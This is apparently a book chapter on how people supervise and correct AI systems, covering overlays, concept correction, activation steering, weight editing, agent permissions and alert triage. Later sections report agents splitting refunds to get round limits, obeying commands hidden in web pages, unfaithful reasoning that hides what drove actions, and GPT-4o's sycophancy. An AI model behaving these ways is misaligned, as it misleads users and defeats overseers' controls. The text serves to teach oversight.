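Many organisations already use a model that nobody can read, and they may need to change its decisions immediately. Suppose a lender lowers its age requirement for some loans from over 30 to over 26. A model trained on old decisions will keep refusing people aged 27 to 30 until somebody relabels the old data or collects enough new data to retrain it. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes a temporary patch, called an overlay, that leaves the model alone and changes the cases that go into it.

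Their worked example goes in the other direction and raises an age limit:

1. The model approves an applicant. A separate program, the explainer, supplies a rule that approximates the model's approvals: the applicant is over 26, earns more than 50,000 and has a master's degree.
2. The user changes "over 26" to "over 30" and leaves the rest of the rule as it is.
3. The overlay compares the two rules. They disagree only about applicants aged 27 to 30 who meet the other conditions, so it stores an instruction to change the age of these applicants to 25, just below the old limit.
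4. When a 28-year-old with a master's degree and a high income applies, the model first decides as usual. If it approves her, the overlay changes her age to 25 and runs the model again.
5. Under a "soft constraint", the lender uses the model's second answer. Under a "hard constraint", it follows the user's edited rule whatever the second answer is.

Relaxing a rule shows why the model is run again. If a lender lowers the age requirement from over 30 to over 26, the overlay can present a 28-year-old applicant to the model as 31. A simple filter would approve her because she now meets the three conditions. The model also takes her debts into account, so it can still refuse her if they are too large for a 31-year-old. The user can correct the one condition they know about without writing rules for everything else.

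Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four public datasets, covering bank marketing, breast cancer, forged banknotes and noughts and crosses. They repeated each experiment 50 times. In the first experiment, soft constraints improved accuracy between retrainings and usually did better than hard constraints. The exception was noughts and crosses, where hard constraints did best because fixed rules decide who wins.

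Soft constraints did much worse in another experiment, in which the researchers trained the underlying model on only 2 per cent of the data. A rival method that retrained the model after every ten newly labelled cases soon overtook the overlay with soft constraints, but the overlay with hard constraints quickly outperformed the rival method. Daly and colleagues suggest that a growing gap between soft and hard constraints could signal that the model needs retraining.

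These results probably overstate how well the method works. No people took part, and the "user" was a program that derived its rules from all of the data, apparently including the cases held out for testing. A real policy expert would make mistakes and not know the right answer in advance.

Daly and colleagues also assume that the rules never conflict. Two rules conflict if one case meets the conditions of both and they give different answers. For example, one manager might add a rule to approve graduates over 26 with high incomes, and another might add a rule to refuse anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. A 29-year-old graduate who started a well-paid job last month meets the conditions of both. The researchers kept their rules free of conflicts and note that a system in use would need to analyse them. A lender with hundreds of rules from different managers would need software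 that finds conflicts before a rule takes effect, and someone with the authority to decide which rule applies.

### Editing an explanation instead of the model

An additive model calculates its decisions from its curves, so editing a curve changes those decisions predictably. The explainer's rule only approximates a model that works differently. The rules were between 90 and 99 per cent accurate on the four datasets that Daly and colleagues used, but a rule can still mislead someone who wants to change a decision that it gets wrong.

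Suppose the lender's model relies mostly on how long people have held a bank account and has no sharp age limit. The explainer produced "over 26" because older people tend to have older accounts. When the overlay changes a 28-year-old's age to 25, her account is still ten years old, so the model approves her again. The manager believes she has raised the age limit, but very little has changed. The overlay may also create an unrealistic applicant, such as a 25-year-old with 12 years of full-time work, and nobody knows how well the model handles such cases.

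A hard constraint would enforce the new limit, but the edited rule would then decide the case instead of the model. A lender may need exactly that to comply with a law, but it should then treat the rule as a separate decision parameter with its own owner and not assume that the model has improved. Wang and colleagues object more generally that edits based on fitted explanations reach only a small part of a model's behaviour and are likely to have unknown effects. They were promoting an editor for readable models, but the account-age example shows how these problems can happen.

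A supervisor can test whether an edit worked by counting the decisions it changes. If last year's records contain 200 approved applicants whom the new limit should affect, and the overlay changes the decision for only 30 of them, the explanation described the model poorly.

*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026), a review of ways for clinicians to correct AI systems already in use, groups interventions that don't require retraining by whether they change the system's output, its input or selected parameters inside it. Overriding a decision changes the output, Daly and colleagues' overlay with soft constraints changes the input, and editing a curve changes internal parameters. The review also shows how little research there is on such corrections, since only 15 studies among the 3,466 records in its search met the criteria. Most opaque models have no obvious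 internal parameter to edit, but some neural networks calculate human-named concepts before reaching a decision, and a person can correct those.

### Seeing a model's workings and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. The results of its four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, were mostly discouraging.

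The participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with a model's help. The researchers showed everyone the same flats and predictions, but varied whether the model had two inputs or eight and whether people could see its weights. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. It therefore priced a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet at about $1.5 million, far too much for a one-bedroom home. The researchers invented this flat to see who would notice the error.

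In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary flats, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the model less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave similar results.

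In the third experiment, a thousand people instead estimated every price before they saw the model, and there was no significant difference between those who saw its weights and those who didn't. This suggested that the weights had distracted people from the flat itself. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some of the 800 participants a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but with it both groups corrected the model more and the difference between them essentially disappeared.

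The participants were not professional supervisors, and they were pricing flats with a simple model, so the results may not apply to a fraud analyst who has used the same system for years. The results are still a reason not to fill a live monitoring screen with weights and curves, assuming they will help. A warning about unusual cases is a better use of the space. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the model's workings until someone asks for them, although they didn't test this.

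The model's workings were very useful to the researchers themselves, who could see that it added a lot to the price for every extra bathroom and so knew what kind of flat it would misprice. People who review a system between decisions can likewise use a readable model to look for cases it will get wrong and set up warnings for them. So a readable model may help periodic and advance oversight much more than it helps someone who has a few seconds for each case.

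### Why people like adjustable models

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) addresses a different problem. People often refuse to use a model once they know it makes mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. In the first study, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real school pupils on a maths test, and could earn more money by being accurate. Most had to choose between using their own predictions and using those of a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

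Only 32 per cent of people chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it, and when they could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount, 73 per cent did. People who could make changes also predicted more accurately on average, because more of them used the model.

The second study, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed in order to choose the model. When nobody could adjust its predictions, 47 per cent chose it. When people could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 per cent chose it, respectively. The study detected no difference between the three limits. In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model predicted better than they did.

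This is encouraging for an organisation whose staff ignore a good model, since letting them make small, tightly limited adjustments may be enough to persuade them to use it. But a control that moves a prediction by two points out of 100 can make people more comfortable with a system while giving them almost no power over it, so supervisors' satisfaction is weak evidence that a control is effective. The participants also adjusted single predictions, which is closer to overriding decisions than to changing a parameter that will affect thousands of them.

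### Making a change safely

A parameter change affects every later case, so it deserves more care than a single override. A careful procedure consists of a replay, a parallel run, a staged release, a version record and a condition for reverting.

A replay runs logged past cases through the changed parameters to see which decisions would differ. The lender's table at the beginning of this section is a simple replay. Reviewers should look at individual cases as well as totals, and at the groups the change affects most. They also need the data as it stood on the day of each decision. If the lender replays an old application with today's credit record, which may already show that the applicant defaulted, the new settings will look far better than they are.

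A parallel run processes today's cases under both the current and the changed settings, but only decisions made under the current settings take effect. This reveals problems that don't show up in old records, such as a missing data feed or a change in who is applying. Based on the replay, the lender would expect the 15 per cent cut-off to refuse about one in seven of the people it now approves. If the parallel run refuses one in four, someone should find out why before the change goes live.

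In a staged release, the lender first applies the new settings to a small, randomly chosen share of real cases, perhaps 5 per cent, and then to a larger share if nothing goes wrong. Random choice gives the lender two comparable groups, whereas a branch manager who picks the first cases may pick easy ones. The lender should run the new settings together with all the other settings that will be in force, since the Patriot crews' standby rule became dangerous only in combination with automatic mode.

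A version record lists who changed what, when and why, along with the old value and the results of the replay. GAM Changer keeps such a record automatically, saving every edit as a snapshot of the whole model with a time, an identifier and a message. Users can return to any earlier snapshot, and they must examine and confirm all their edits before they can save the model. One of the data scientists thought the history would help with writing documentation for auditors. The lender's log should also record the version number used for each decision, or nobody will be able to find the affected applicants if the lender later has to reopen old cases.

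The lender should write down the condition for reverting before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the change. Because a default may take a year to appear, it needs an earlier sign, such as missed first payments. It might decide to restore the old cut-off if more than 4 per cent of new borrowers miss their first payment, or if approvals fall by a third more than the replay predicted. Someone on duty must have the authority to restore the old version without calling a meeting.

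### Why replay cannot judge a looser cut-off

The lender could work out the effect of tightening its cut-off because it had lent to everyone in the table and knew who had repaid. A lender testing a looser cut-off lacks this information for the extra people it would approve. Suppose a more cautious lender has always refused applicants above 10 per cent and wants to raise its cut-off to 13 per cent. The replay shows that it would have approved another 1,000 people, but none of them got a loan, so nobody knows how many would have defaulted.

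The lender could rely on the model's own estimate, which might be 11.5 per cent for this group. At that rate, each loan would earn about £35 on average. But the model was trained on approved applicants, who may differ from refused ones in ways the data doesn't show. If loan officers used to turn away applicants whose documents looked suspicious, the risky-looking people who did get loans were probably more reliable than those who were refused. The true default rate among the refused applicants could be 20 per cent, in which case each loan would lose £160 on average.

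The most direct way to find out is to lend to some of them. The lender could approve 200 randomly chosen applicants between 10 and 13 per cent and wait. If the model is right, about 23 of them will default. If the true rate is 20 per cent, about 40 will, a difference too large to put down to chance. In that case the trial would cost the lender £32,000, compared with £160,000 if it had approved all 1,000. Defaulting also damages the borrowers' credit records, so the lender should keep the trial no larger than it needs to be. A parallel run can't replace the trial, because it doesn't give anybody a loan.

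A fraud filter has the same gap in its records, since a bank often can't tell whether a payment it blocked was honest. The asthma pattern has a similar cause, because the decision to give those patients intensive care affected the outcomes that hospitals recorded. Nobody knows how they would have fared without it. A replay on the hospital's records could make the corrected model look less accurate than the original, since patients with asthma really did die less often. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care at random just to collect better data. A lender can get the missing information by accepting a limited number of bad loans, but a hospital usually has to rely on doctors' judgement about which patterns in the curves would be dangerous to act on.

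## Showing and changing what drives neural networks and language-model agents

A neural network has nothing like the debt curve that shows how an additive model treats debt. The network calculates its decisions from weights, which are numbers that a training program adjusts until the network's answers fit its examples. Weights are decision parameters, because changing them changes what the network decides. Anyone who has the file can display them, but a supervisor would learn almost nothing from looking at them.

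It is hard to tell from a neural network's weights what drives its decisions, partly because there are so many of them. Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small language model, has about nine billion, and looking at one every second would take 285 years. The greater obstacle is that a single weight has no fixed effect. Suppose a neuron, one unit of the network, calculates 2 × debt − income and outputs zero if the result is negative. Changing the 2 to 1.5 cuts the output from 12 to 7 for an applicant with a debt of 10 and an income of 8. For an applicant with a debt of 3 and the same income, the output is zero either way. Thousands of other neurons then process the output, so the same 7 could help one applicant and harm another.

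Neurons rarely stand for one thing. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that a language model represents more concepts than it has room to keep apart, so the same neuron responds to several unrelated ones. If a neuron responds to both debt and football, turning it down to reduce the influence of debt also affects how the model handles football.

Developers have therefore looked for other things that a person can see and change:

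| What a person changes | What they see | How soon it works | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predicted concept | Named findings, such as "bone spur" | At once | One case |
| The internal state, by steering | A label and a strength setting | From the next word | Every answer while steering is on |
| A stored fact, by editing weights | Answers before and after the edit | Within minutes | Every later answer, sometimes on unrelated subjects |
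| Behaviour in general, by retraining | Training examples and test scores | Often after days or weeks | Every later answer |
| Written instructions | Ordinary text | From the next conversation | Every conversation that uses them |
| Permissions and limits | A list of tools and amounts | From the next action | Every action that goes through the tool |

### Correcting named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) divided a network into two parts so that people could see and correct what passes between them. In their main example, the first part takes a knee X-ray and rates ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part predicts the severity of arthritis from those ratings alone.

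Suppose the second part uses a simple formula with only two findings:

severity = 0.2 + 0.6 × bone spurs + 0.7 × narrowing

The first part rates the bone spurs at 2 and the narrowing at 1, so the predicted severity is 2.1. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the spur rating to 0. The prediction immediately falls to 0.9. She can make this correction and see exactly why the prediction changed without knowing how the network reads pixels.

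Her correction is an override, so it affects only this patient. To help later patients whose X-rays have the same flaw, a developer would have to retrain the first part or change how much weight the second part gives to bone spurs.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from a study of knee arthritis, with severity on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting two findings per X-ray reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Even without corrections, the concept models were about as accurate as an ordinary network. In a second task, identifying 200 bird species, the best concept model got 20 per cent wrong, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network. A program made the corrections by replacing the model's ratings with the recorded ones, which is equivalent to having a user who always checks the right findings and never makes a mistake.

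Real users do less well. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) studied 705 people, who each classified ten items chosen so that the model was right on eight. Some people worked alone, some saw the model's answer, and others also saw six concepts behind the answer. Some of those who saw the concepts could change them.

People working alone told two species of sparrow apart correctly 73 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 79 per cent for those who saw only the model's answer and 83 per cent for those who could change concepts, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. It became significant only when Bogani and colleagues left out the 30 of 86 people who never changed a concept, which raised accuracy to 86 per cent. The remaining people may have been more motivated to begin with. The researchers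 doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out the same kind of people in their other study did not change the result.

In that study, people had to say which emails were fraudulent. The concepts, such as "time pressure", were more a matter of judgement than the colour of a bird's chest. People were right about as often when they changed a concept (82 per cent) as when they didn't (83 per cent). Correcting concepts is therefore most promising where a person can check a concept more easily than the final decision. Even with the sparrows, people changed only a third of the concepts the model had got wrong, although they had nothing else to supervise.

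### When a correct correction makes things worse

A rating for bone spurs should depend only on bone spurs, but one network in *Concept Bottleneck Models* had learned to use its ratings for something else. Its developers had trained it mainly to predict severity and had given little weight to the concepts. When the program supplied the true findings, the network's predictions became slightly worse. A year later, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images.

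Researchers call this leakage, because a concept's rating carries information that doesn't belong to that concept. Suppose a knee has no bone spurs but has another sign of arthritis that isn't on the list of findings. In training, the network has learned to record that sign by raising the bone spur rating to 1.5. With a narrowing of 1, it predicts a severity of 1.8, close to the true grade of 2. When the radiologist correctly changes the spur rating to 0, she also erases the information about the other sign, and the prediction falls to 0.9.

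According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the extra information can come from the final answer or from other concepts. Measures of both kinds of leakage predicted well how much a model would benefit from corrections, so a buyer could ask for these measures.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that preventing leakage altogether is often impractical because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales will do badly unless it can get that information another way. He proposes allowing leakage but training the model so that it also predicts well when somebody has corrected every concept.

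A supervisor will seldom correct every concept, however. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when only some concepts have been corrected. They trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With the training that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, the models did slightly better once all 50 concepts were right. But in 91 per cent of the orders, the average error was higher at some point than it had been before any corrections.

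The increases were small. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty in training for every correction that made a prediction worse. This cut the average worst increase by 93 per cent and left overall accuracy at about 78 per cent, but 51 per cent of the orders still contained a harmful point. The researchers suggest that partial corrections produce combinations that were not in the training data, much as an overlay can.

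The harm tended to be greater when the concepts left out more of the information that mattered for the prediction. Anyone buying such a model for supervisors should therefore ask how accurate it is after one, two or three corrections. A test that corrects every concept, or none, would not reflect how people will actually use the model.

### Steering a model's internal state

Most networks have no layer of named concepts, but researchers can often find traces of a concept in the internal state. This is the list of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next, and a language model calculates such a list for every small piece of text. Activation steering adds a direction to it:

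h′ = h + αv

Here h is the internal state, v is the direction, and α sets how strongly to push. One common way to find v is to average the internal state over texts that show some trait and subtract the average over texts that don't. If h is (2, 1, −1), v is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α is 5, the new state is (5, 1, 3). In real models, h and v each have thousands of numbers. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait, and an α of 0 turns steering off.

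A supervisor would see only a label, such as "flattery", and a slider for α. Moving the slider takes effect from the next piece of text, without retraining, and an operator could use different settings for different customers. However, steering a model requires changing its internal state as it runs. Organisations that run an openly released model can do this, but those that use a model through a supplier's service usually can't.

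*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how to check that the direction v causes a change. The researchers calculated v from half of their 100 test items and tested it on the other half, adding it at layer 40 for every piece of text. The model always output its most likely next word, so chance couldn't explain a difference between two answers. They also ran everything with the steering strength α at 0, which would reveal any differences caused by the software rather than by steering.

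Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering a model with telling it what to do. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they tried to make two versions of Gemma 2 work the concept into answers to ordinary requests. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on including the concept, on following the request and on fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer about the bridge that ignored the request got 0.

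Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a passage. They measured detection by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Changing the model's answers (0 to 2) | Detecting a concept (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Best method of further training | 0.741 | Not tested |
| Best steering method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
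| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Plain instructions did best at changing answers. Their score improved from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the best steering method did slightly worse on the larger model. With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the user's request. A supervisor who steers more strongly may therefore get more of the trait but less of the help the user asked for.

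The difference between averages, the simplest steering method, was one of the best ways to detect a concept but was poor at changing answers. This suggests using such directions to monitor a model before relying on them to control it. But the passages were artificial and may have been easy to classify, since a program that only counted words scored 0.914.

Sparse autoencoders did worst in the table. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits the internal state into many thousands of features, each ideally matching one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench was unfair to these autoencoders because a language model had labelled the features, often badly. They instead matched features to the tags that people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and chose a separate strength for each feature.

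With these changes, the features came close to one of the further-training methods in AxBench but still fell short of written instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the features that best matched a tag and passed a test of their influence on the model's output. A supervisor who wants to control a particular behaviour might not find a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison favours instructions, since developers train language models to follow them. That objection is fair in research on how models work, but a supervisor can use whichever method works best.

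Steering one behaviour also tends to change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found widespread side effects across 67 behaviours in three openly available models. The effects were often lopsided, so steering towards one behaviour might strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. Many of these effects could be forecast before steering, which would help an operator decide what to test. An operator who reduces a model's flattery, for example, should still check whether it has also become less willing to admit uncertainty.

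### Editing a stored association

Steering lasts only until someone turns it off, whereas weight editing changes the network itself, usually to replace one fact. Suppose a bank has moved its complaints office from Leeds to Cardiff, but its customer-service model still sends people to Leeds. Retraining would be slow and expensive, so the bank wants to change only the model's association between the office and Leeds.

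Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one of the best-known methods in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treated a layer's weights, W, as a kind of memory. When the layer receives an input k that represents the complaints office, it returns Wk, which helps later layers to produce "Leeds". The method first finds an output v* that leads to "Cardiff" instead. In simplified form, it then changes the weights to:

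W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k now gives exactly v*, so the edit has worked for this input. But for any other input q, the output changes by:

(v* − Wk) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

The last fraction measures how much q overlaps with k. If the mortgage office has an overlap of 0.3, its output shifts by 30 per cent of the change meant for the complaints office, and the model may start sending mortgage customers to Cardiff as well. The full method accounts for inputs the layer commonly receives, which reduces this kind of damage but can't rule it out.

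An edit can also change too little. If a model is edited to say that the office has moved, it should also give new directions and a new telephone code. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, found that editing methods often failed to update related facts. Putting the new fact in the model's prompt worked better.

For several years, published tests nevertheless gave editing methods almost perfect scores. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) explained why in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. Many tests used teacher forcing, in which the test program supplies the correct beginning of the answer at every step. If the right answer is "Cardiff city centre", the model gets credit for writing "city" after the program has supplied "Cardiff". The program also stops the model at the right length, so the model can't make the answer wrong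 by adding "or Leeds".

When Yang and colleagues let the edited models write their own answers to realistic questions, success fell from more than 95 per cent to 38.5 per cent. When they made edits one after another, as an organisation would have to over time, the methods failed badly within 1,000 edits. A later paper, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), reported that leading methods failed even when a question simply contained a negation. This suggests that an edit may link a subject to a new word without changing what the model treats as true.

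A bank that edits a model's weights to change a fact should ask about that fact in many different wordings, let the model answer freely, and test related and unrelated facts too. It should also keep the original weights, because a second edit does not reliably undo the first. For an office address, putting the new address in a document that the model consults would be simpler. Staff can read the document, correct it and see who changed it.

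### Instructions, permissions and limits

Many AI agents are language models connected to tools, such as a payment system or a web browser. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) distinguish the model from the software around it, which they call the harness. The harness contains the written instructions, the list of tools, the agent's passwords, its spending limits and any points where it must ask for approval. Most organisations can usually edit the harness, even when a supplier controls the model.

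Suppose a shop's agent handles refunds, and the manager doesn't want it to pay more than £50 without approval. She can give it the instruction "Ask a member of staff before refunding more than £50." Everybody can understand this, and the agent will receive it in its next conversation. But the agent may not always follow it. If the rule applies to 10,000 requests a day and the agent follows it 99.9 per cent of the time, it will break the rule ten times a day.

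The manager can also have the payment tool reject any refund above £50 unless the request carries a code from a member of staff. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so it works whatever the model writes and however well it reasons. Zhu and Cai make the more general point that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, or reason poorly and have broad access.

However, the agent could respond to a £200 claim with four refunds of £50, so the manager also needs limits per customer and per day. These limits don't establish whether a customer deserves a refund, so she still depends on the instruction "Refund only damaged goods" and on the model's judgement of a photograph. The safest approach is to use permissions for the limits that matter most and can be stated exactly, and instructions for the rest.

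Escalation rules, which define when an agent must turn to a person, can be instructions to the model or rules built into the harness. An instruction such as "Ask for help if you are unsure" depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, whereas a harness rule can pause the agent after three failed payments whether or not the model detects any.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a way to let a coding agent work with fewer requests for human approval. By default, Claude Code, which writes and runs software, asked for approval before every file change and command, so people could not easily leave it to work on a long task. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks each action for dangers such as mass file deletion or data theft before it runs. Actions that the classifier considers safe go ahead. It blocks risky ones, and Claude then has to try something else. If Claude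 keeps attempting blocked actions, it eventually has to ask the user for permission.

This moves the user from in the loop to on the loop for most actions. The classifier acts at the agent's speed, but unlike the £50 limit it makes judgements, which can be wrong. Anthropic warned that the classifier might let through a risky action when the user's intention was unclear or when it lacked information about the user's systems, and that it would sometimes block harmless actions. The company still recommended using auto mode in an isolated environment. Administrators could turn auto mode off for their whole organisation, so the form of supervision was also a parameter they could change.

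Instructions are so easy to change that people may forget to test the changes. Each change should go through the same replay, staged release and version recording as a new cut-off. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a tester has to run each case several times. A single successful run shows very little, because an agent that follows an instruction in 95 per cent of attempts will follow it eight times in a row only 66 per cent of the time.

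An agent's steps also depend on each other, which complicates replay. Suppose that under the old instructions the agent looked up an order and then paid a refund. Under the new ones it first writes to the customer, and the log doesn't contain the reply she would have sent. A replay can therefore show where the agent's behaviour first changes, but not how the case would have ended. To find that out, the shop needs a test copy of its systems with simulated customers, or a small trial with real ones.

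Parts of the harness that look merely technical also affect decisions. Zhu and Cai describe research in which redesigning a coding agent's commands and feedback changed how well it performed, even though the model stayed the same. So a new tool description needs testing as much as a new rule does. Tests should also include hostile text, since an agent may follow commands hidden in a web page or email that it was only supposed to read.

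### What written reasoning can show

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. To a supervisor, this looks like a readable explanation of the decision, which the model's weights don't provide. If an agent refuses a refund and its reasoning mentions that the customer missed a 30-day deadline, the supervisor will naturally conclude that the agent refused because of the deadline.

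Someone who relies on an agent's stated reasoning may be wrong about what drove its actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says that agents can mislead people about their behaviour with reasoning that doesn't reflect what drove an action and with reports that conceal failures. In research the paper cites, even some experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

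In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and checked how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and the questions were artificial, so the exact figures may not apply to newer agents.

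There is no sign that the problem has gone away as models have improved. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, which is the extent to which someone reading a model's reasoning can tell what the model is doing. When a supplier replaces a model, a supervisor who relied on the old model's reasoning should therefore check whether the new model's reasoning can be relied on too.

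Written reasoning can still be useful, even when it is incomplete. If an agent writes that it is about to get round a spending limit, someone should stop it. Reasoning that looks harmless is much weaker evidence, because it may leave out whatever drove the action. The record of what the agent did, which tools it used and what they returned is a better basis for checking its conduct.

The manager can also test the agent's stated reason. She copies the refund request into a test system, changes the date so that the customer meets the deadline, and runs it ten times. If the agent now pays, the deadline probably mattered. If it still refuses, something else was enough to cause the refusal, and she can vary the customer's name, the product or the wording of the complaint to find out what. This takes too long for live supervision, but it suits a periodic review of decisions that look wrong.

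### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a change to the model behind ChatGPT because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025) and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The case is useful because OpenAI changed both the model's instructions and its weights, and dated each change.

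The fault came from training. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving users' saved memories and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The new score may have rewarded agreement with users, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

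Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured flattery. OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm but left the new weights in place.

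On Monday 28 April, about three days after the faulty version of GPT-4o was fully released, OpenAI began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI could roll back the update without finding the weights responsible for flattery, which would have been very difficult. It only needed to have kept the previous version and to know that it behaved better. But the rollback also removed whatever was good about the update. OpenAI recognised that the faulty model could reinforce people's doubts, anger or impulsive plans, and the rollback changed only later answers, so it couldn't undo the effects of any advice people had already followed.

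A staged release had not prevented the problem, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery can improve that result. The lender in the earlier example would have the same problem if it judged a looser cut-off by how pleased its new borrowers were. OpenAI decided to add tests for flattery and to have some users try new versions and comment before release. It also said it would block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when test results were good, which would have given the expert testers' doubts more weight in April.

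## Monitoring many decisions at once

If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and a supervisor has time to review 200, the way the organisation picks those 200 determines which faults she can find and correct. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update, for instance, could reveal only problems that made users like the answers less.

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection. The supervisor looks for cues that something is wrong until she has enough evidence to step in. The cues have to reach her in time, and she has to notice them and interpret them correctly. A cue in another department's log is no use to her, however attentive she is. Four kinds of evidence are common, and each leaves some failures out of sight:

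| What the supervisor sees | What she can find | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about single decisions | Familiar kinds of error, soon after they happen | Errors that the detector doesn't recognise |
| Random samples | Frequent errors, including kinds nobody expected | Rare errors |
| Aggregate trends | Changes across many decisions, such as a rise in refusals | Which decisions were wrong, and faults that affect a small group |
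| Execution traces, which record an agent's steps | The point where one task went wrong | Steps that the agent misreported, and patterns across tasks |

### How many alerts are real

Imagine that a bank's system makes 100,000 payment decisions a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. A detector scores every decision and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. It catches 90 per cent of the wrong decisions and also flags 2 per cent of the correct ones:

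real alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

Reviewers therefore get 2,088 alerts a day, of which 4.3 per cent are real. At two minutes each, the alerts take about 70 hours to review, a day's work for nine people.

A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent produces about 20 false alerts for every wrong decision, because there are 999 correct decisions for every wrong one. Alerts therefore become less useful as the system improves. If it gets only 1 decision in 10,000 wrong, the same detector produces about 2,009 alerts, of which nine are real. The reviewers do almost the same amount of work to find a tenth as many errors.

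The bank can move the threshold, which changes both rates at once. The figures for the loose and strict thresholds here are invented, but any detector involves the same trade-off:

| Threshold | Errors caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98 | 5,994 | 1.6 per cent | 203 hours |
| Original | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3 per cent | 70 hours |
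| Strict | 70 | 300 | 19 per cent | 12 hours |

The original threshold catches 20 more errors than the strict one and takes 57 more hours of review, or nearly three hours for each extra error. The loose threshold catches another eight, at about 17 hours each. If an hour of review costs £30, the bank pays about £86 for each of the first 20 extra errors and £500 for each of the last eight.

The calculation changes if the bank can't hire nine reviewers. Two people working eight hours each can read 480 alerts a day. At the original threshold, that is less than a quarter of the queue, and they would find about 21 errors if they read alerts in order of arrival. At the strict threshold, the detector is less sensitive, but they could read all 370 alerts and find 70 errors, more than three times as many. Keeping the original threshold and reading the highest-scoring alerts first would work at least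 as well. In either case, the bank should record how many alerts nobody opened, because a detector that flags 90 per cent of errors is of little use if most of its alerts go unread.

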